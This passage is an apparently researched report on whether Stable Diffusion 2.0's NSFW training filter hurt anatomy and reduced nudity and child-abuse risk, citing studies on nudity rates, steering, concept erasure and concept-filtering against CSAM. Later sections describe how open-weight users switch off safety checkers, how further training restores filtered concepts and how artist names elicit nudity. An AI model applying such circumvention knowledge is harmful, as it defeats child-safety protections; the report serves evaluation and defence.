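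None of the three measures assesses anatomy specifically either. *Diffusion-HPC* (2023) presents a method for correcting the human figures that Stable Diffusion draws. The corrections left FID roughly unchanged for whole pictures and improved it only when it was calculated on the people alone, without the background. An extra finger has very little effect on a score that summarizes 30,000 whole pictures. The choice of measure can also change which version ranks higher. *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models* (2023) compared how often various attributes appear in real and generated pictures, and found version 1.5 closer to reality than 2.1, although 1.5 is reputed to have a worse FID.

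Another model in *No Safe Dose* resembles version 2.0 more closely. To build its training set, Friedrich and colleagues started from the images LlavaGuard rated safe and kept only those that three other classifiers also passed, which discarded another 14.7%. About 93% of the discarded images were flagged by just one of the three, so many were probably harmless. The stricter filter reduced unsafe outputs from 16.6% to 13.6%. But the paper gives no FID, CLIPScore or ImageReward for this model, so its finding that filtering does not worsen these scores does not extend to a filter with many false positives. The paper also omits these scores for a model trained on 1.49 million real images from *MONET*.

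The experiment does give some support to the text encoder as a rival explanation. When Friedrich and colleagues replaced their usual encoder with OpenAI's CLIP and kept the full collection, ImageReward fell from −1.191 to −1.487, more than eight times the change from removing the unsafe images. Their two encoders are less alike than the two that Stability AI used, so the effect in Stable Diffusion may have been smaller.

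### How to settle the question

To settle the question, researchers would train the same model three times on real web images, with the same encoder and number of steps, and vary only the punsafe threshold. One run would have no NSFW filter, one would use a threshold of 0.98, and one would use 0.1. The test prompts would ask for clothed people in ordinary and difficult poses, and raters would judge the bodies and hands without knowing which model made each picture.

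Two more training runs would make the result easier to interpret. One would remove the same number of images as the 0.1 threshold does, but choose them at random, to show whether the number of images matters or only their content. The other would remove only images that people had confirmed to be sexual. If that model drew human figures as poorly as the one trained at 0.1, it would mean that the model needed the nudity itself to learn anatomy, and that a more accurate classifier would not have helped.

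Much of the method for testing this already exists. In the user study for *Diffusion-HPC*, six people who did not know the source of the pictures chose the one with the more plausible pose and anatomy from each of 100 pairs. For prompts, researchers could use the captions of the 8,236 MSCOCO photographs with clearly visible people that *HyperHuman* (2023) selected with a person detector and a pose estimator. Training images are harder to find, because collections such as *MONET* have already been filtered and cannot be used to train a model on unfiltered images.

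Training all five models with three random seeds each would take a moderate amount of compute, fewer than 2,000 GPU-hours, given that Friedrich and colleagues used about 2,600 for 21 training runs. Such a small model may draw hands so badly in every run that raters cannot tell the thresholds apart. If the model can draw passable hands without a filter and does clearly worse at a threshold of 0.1, the users were right about the cause. If its figures are equally good at every threshold, the new encoder and the shorter training at high resolution become more likely causes.

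## Did the filter prevent the images it was meant to prevent?

Researchers have measured how often different versions of Stable Diffusion produce nudity. They can't do the same for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because creating it is a crime even in a laboratory. The evidence on Mostaque's main aim, keeping children and sexual content apart, is therefore indirect.

### Nudity in versions 1 and 2

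The usual test for nudity is I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts". In *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), Schramowski, Brack and colleagues took its 4,703 prompts from real users of image generators, choosing ones that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. The prompts cover seven categories, including sexual content, violence and self-harm. Many don't mention anything objectionable, so a list of banned words would miss them.

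Two programs are usually used to check the results. NudeNet detects particular body parts and classifies them as covered or exposed, while Q16 detects a much wider range of offensive content. For *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023), Brack, Friedrich and colleagues made ten images per prompt with each version. They counted an image as inappropriate if NudeNet found exposed genitals or Q16 flagged anything.

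| Share of inappropriate pictures | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual prompts in I2P | 29% | 29% | 23% | 22% |
| All I2P prompts | 38% | 38% | 36% | 35% |

On sexual prompts, the share fell by about a fifth between versions 1.5 and 2.0. It didn't rise again in 2.1, despite the looser filter. Perhaps most explicit pictures score above 0.98, so both filters removed them.

Results for the worst prompts hardly improved. Brack and colleagues estimated that the worst prompt in a random batch of 25 gave inappropriate pictures 87% of the time in version 1.5 and 86% of the time in versions 2.0 and 2.1.

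The filter may not account for the whole fall from 29% to 23%, because Stability AI changed the text encoder at the same time. MultiFusion, another model in the test, combines the image network of version 1.4 with a different encoder, and its share on sexual prompts was 22%. A new encoder can apparently make as much difference as everything that changed between 1.4 and 2.0. The choice of prompts also lowers version 2's share. Users wrote them for version 1, and many of the sexual ones rely on the names of artists known for nudes, which the new encoder often fails to recognise. Still, Friedrich and colleagues kept the encoder fixed in *No Safe Dose* and also found a modest drop in unsafe pictures after filtering, so the filter probably caused part of the fall.

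The classifiers make mistakes too. Brack and colleagues warn that Q16 flags some unobjectionable pictures, and that neither program was designed for AI-generated images. Heng and Soh (2023) checked some of NudeNet's results by eye for *Selective Amnesia*, a paper on making models forget things. Of 16 pictures NudeNet had flagged for female genitals, only 10 showed any, and it often mistook male chests for female ones. A detector may also overlook a badly drawn body, so if version 2.0 really was worse at anatomy, it could look safer than it was.

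Heng and Soh used NudeNet to count exposed body parts in pictures from versions 1.4 and 2.1. They made one picture for each I2P prompt and another 1,000 with a direct prompt for a naked person. Each exposed part was counted separately, so one picture could add several to the total.

| Exposed body parts detected | I2P, 1.4 | I2P, 2.1 | Direct request, 1.4 | Direct request, 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
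| Female breasts | 295 | 154 | 1,389 | 685 |
| Female genitals | 23 | 14 | 453 | 201 |
| Buttocks | 40 | 24 | 110 | 149 |
| Male breasts | 21 | 12 | 8 | 110 |
| Armpits, bellies and feet | 424 | 345 | 1,882 | 1,637 |

Version 2.1 produced about half as many exposed breasts as version 1.4 on both tests, a larger reduction than Brack and colleagues found. But it could still draw naked people, and produced hundreds of them on request.

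For *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues ran the same 4,703 prompts through version 2.0. NudeNet found exposed body parts in 417 pictures, 48% fewer than the 796 from version 1.4. Heng and Soh's I2P counts, including a few for male genitals, add up to 809 for version 1.4 and 555 for 2.1, a fall of only 31%. The two papers may have counted slightly differently, but their figures for 1.4 are close, so the looser filter may have let some nudity back in. Brack and colleagues could easily have missed this, because they had NudeNet count only genitals.

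A test with other prompts and another classifier also found a partial improvement. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,334 prompts from five sources and checked the resulting pictures with Stable Diffusion's safety checker. It flagged 20.9% of the pictures from version 1.5, 14.4% from 2.1 and 11.3% from SDXL, a larger model that Stability AI released in July 2023. Version 2.1 improved most on prompts with openly sexual words. It still drew nude women when a prompt named certain artists, sometimes even when the prompt also asked for clothes. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate those artists with nudity rather than with their style.

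### Steering the model away from nudity

Brack and colleagues think developers should rely less on filtering. In their view, a model trained on inappropriate pictures has learned what they look like, and a program can use that information to steer the model away from them while it generates an image.

Stable Diffusion already uses a form of steering to follow prompts. At each step the image network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference between the two. Schramowski and colleagues added a third estimate, for a text that lists unwanted things such as nudity and violence. In the notation used earlier, the program removes the noise

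$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + s\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) - \gamma\right]$$

where $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)$ is the estimate without a prompt and $s$ sets how strongly the picture follows the prompt. The correction $\gamma$ points towards the unwanted content, so subtracting it moves the picture away. The program sets $\gamma$ to zero wherever the prompt isn't leading towards that content, which leaves harmless pictures largely unchanged.

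With a related method called SEGA, Brack and colleagues cut the share of inappropriate pictures on sexual prompts from 29% to 5% for version 1.5. Ordinary negative prompts, which Stability AI suggested as a remedy for extra fingers, cut it to 8%. Both methods reduced inappropriate pictures far more than the change from 1.5 to 2.0 did. Steering is also easier to adjust, because a developer can rewrite the list of unwanted things in a minute, whereas a new filter requires a new training run. This is useful because what counts as inappropriate differs between countries and between, say, an art class and a children's app.

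The results don't support the whole argument, though. Steering worked slightly better on the filtered versions, bringing 2.0 down to 4% and 2.1 down to 3%. It should have worked less well if a model had to see a lot of nudity before a program could steer it away. Either the filtered models had still seen enough nudity or they needed very little, and in both cases a developer can filter the training data and also steer the model.

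A more serious problem is that steering works only if people leave it switched on. Gandikota and colleagues point out that anyone who has a model's parameters can easily get around safeguards of this kind. Similarly, Schramowski and colleagues found that Lexica, an image-generation website, produced pictures that version 1's safety checker would have withheld. Steering therefore suits closed generators such as Midjourney, or users who don't want to see nudity by accident, but it does little about the people Mostaque was worried about.

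Gandikota and colleagues propose a third approach, changing the finished model's parameters to stop it from drawing nudity. Their altered version of 1.4 produced 134 pictures with exposed body parts, compared with 417 for version 2.0, and its FID on everyday captions was slightly better than the original's. They consider such a model safe to distribute because it has no separate safeguard to switch off. But a user could train it further, and research on filtering out images of children suggests that this would bring the nudity back.

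### Keeping children and sexual content apart

Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and the non-profit All Tech Is Human now make much the same case for separation as Mostaque did. They recommend removing images of children from any training data that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow these recommendations, according to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025).

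Stability AI had removed sexual content from the training data but kept images of children. Creţu and colleagues tested the opposite choice. For legal and ethical reasons, they used pictures of a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for CSAM. They removed children from the training data but left glasses in, then measured how easily the model could still produce a child wearing glasses.

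The researchers first had to find the pictures that showed children. They compared more than 20 automatic methods, and the best found 94% of them. In a collection of billions of pictures, the 6% it missed would come to millions. The same method wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children. On the smaller of the two datasets, it removed 27% of all the pictures, although only about 7% showed a child. LAION's classifier has a similar weakness with pictures of women, so a filter can remove many harmless pictures and still miss some of those it is meant to remove.

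Creţu and colleagues then trained models with the design of Stable Diffusion 1 on 2.3 million and 34 million pictures, with and without the filter, keeping everything else the same. Nobody has made such a comparison for version 2.0. Human raters judged whether each picture showed a child wearing glasses. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $r$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

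$$1 - (1 - r)^n$$

and the researchers calculated how many attempts it takes for this chance to reach 95%. The filter made success less likely, but 12 attempts or fewer were still enough. They concluded that the filter gives limited protection to a closed model, one that people can use but not alter. A company that runs a closed model can add other safeguards, and the study didn't measure how well these would work together with a filter.

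Creţu and colleagues found that filtering gave no protection for open-weight models. After they trained the filtered models further, these needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones. A perfect detector wouldn't have solved the problem either. They showed this with a Pokémon character that first appeared in November 2022, too late to be in version 1.4's training data. The original model never drew the character. After further training, it combined the character with glasses in 87 of 100 pictures.

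The filter also damaged related concepts. One of the filtered models had more trouble drawing playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures had children in them. The filtered models drew older women for the prompt "mother", and one of them tended to make photographs of women look more like paintings. A standard measure of image quality showed no significant change in most of the tests, much as FID can fail to detect an extra finger. A second filter with fewer false positives fixed some of these problems but caused others.

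Creţu and colleagues also describe a much more drastic filter. OpenAI removed all people from a model's training data, and afterwards its researchers could not get the model to draw a person. This prevents people from making CSAM with the model as released, but few users would want an image generator that can't draw people.

Several of these findings probably also apply to Stability AI's filter. Automatic detection misses some pictures, a model can learn from the ones that remain, and further training can restore what the filter took out. The nudity tests confirm that version 2.0 had learned from images that got through the filter.

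The exact numbers don't apply to Stable Diffusion 2.0. LAION's classifier may catch more or less than 94% of sexual pictures at a threshold of 0.1, and sexual content is harder to define than childhood, which is one reason Creţu and colleagues chose to filter out children. They also trained on far fewer pictures than Stability AI did, and they expect filters to protect larger models even less, because more unwanted pictures remain after a larger dataset is filtered. Glasses are also a simple addition to a face. Sexual content might be harder for a model to combine with a child, in which case the experiment underestimates the protection. The researchers acknowledge this limit, which no one can legally test.

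### Abuse images in the training data

The training data contained some CSAM, though Mostaque's argument assumed it had none. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studies online harm, reported more than 1,000 links to suspected CSAM in LAION-5B. David Thiel, who wrote the report, described the work in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). Without looking at the pictures, he sent the links to a service that recognises known abuse images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed the matches.

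LAION withdrew the dataset at once and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. LAION (2024) used child-protection organisations' lists of known material to find and remove 2,236 links, including 1,008 that Stanford had reported. Thiel guessed that the true number might be two to five times what he had found. LAION regards 2,236 as an upper limit and thinks that many of the links no longer worked. But that limit covers only material the organisations already knew about, so any unreported abuse images would add to the total.

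Stability AI's filter clearly helped here. LAION reports that the overwhelming majority of the matches had a punsafe score above 0.99, so both the 0.1 and 0.98 thresholds would have excluded them. Keeping these pictures out matters whatever the model learns from them, because each one records the abuse of a real child. Excluding them probably did less to limit what the model could draw, since a couple of thousand pictures are a tiny part of 5.8 billion, and Thiel shares Mostaque's worry about models combining children with adult content.

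For the safer edition of its new dataset, LAION removed everything with a score above 0.45, because inspection had shown that this eliminates most NSFW images. This and the other deletions removed about 3% of the original dataset. Stability AI's threshold was much stricter than LAION's for version 2.0 and much looser for version 2.1.

### People kept using version 1.5

Version 2.0's filter had no effect on the earlier, unfiltered version 1.5, which many people kept building on. Brack and colleagues tested popular fine-tuned models in 2023, and the two general-purpose ones were both based on version 1. Those two produced inappropriate images on 26% and 28% of attempts with sexual prompts, about as often as version 1.5 itself. A third model, which its makers had tuned for sexualised images, did so on 44% of attempts.

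Thiel told Hendrix at the end of 2023 that there were probably thousands of models based on 1.5, and that their makers had mainly made them better at producing explicit content. He also knew of at least five recent cases in which people had apparently used models derived from Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of schoolchildren. His report recommended that platforms stop distributing models based on 1.5 unless someone had added safety measures. In the days after it came out, he had not heard of any platform that had stopped.

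None of this shows how many people moved to version 2 and how many stayed with version 1, because nobody has published a count of users by version and thousands of derived models might have only a few users each. But the complaints about 2.0 gave people a reason to stay. If the strict filter did make the model worse at drawing people, it also made the unfiltered version more attractive, including to anyone who wanted the pictures Mostaque was trying to prevent. Three years after 2.0's release, Creţu and colleagues chose the design of version 1 for their experiments because it was popular with people who make CSAM.
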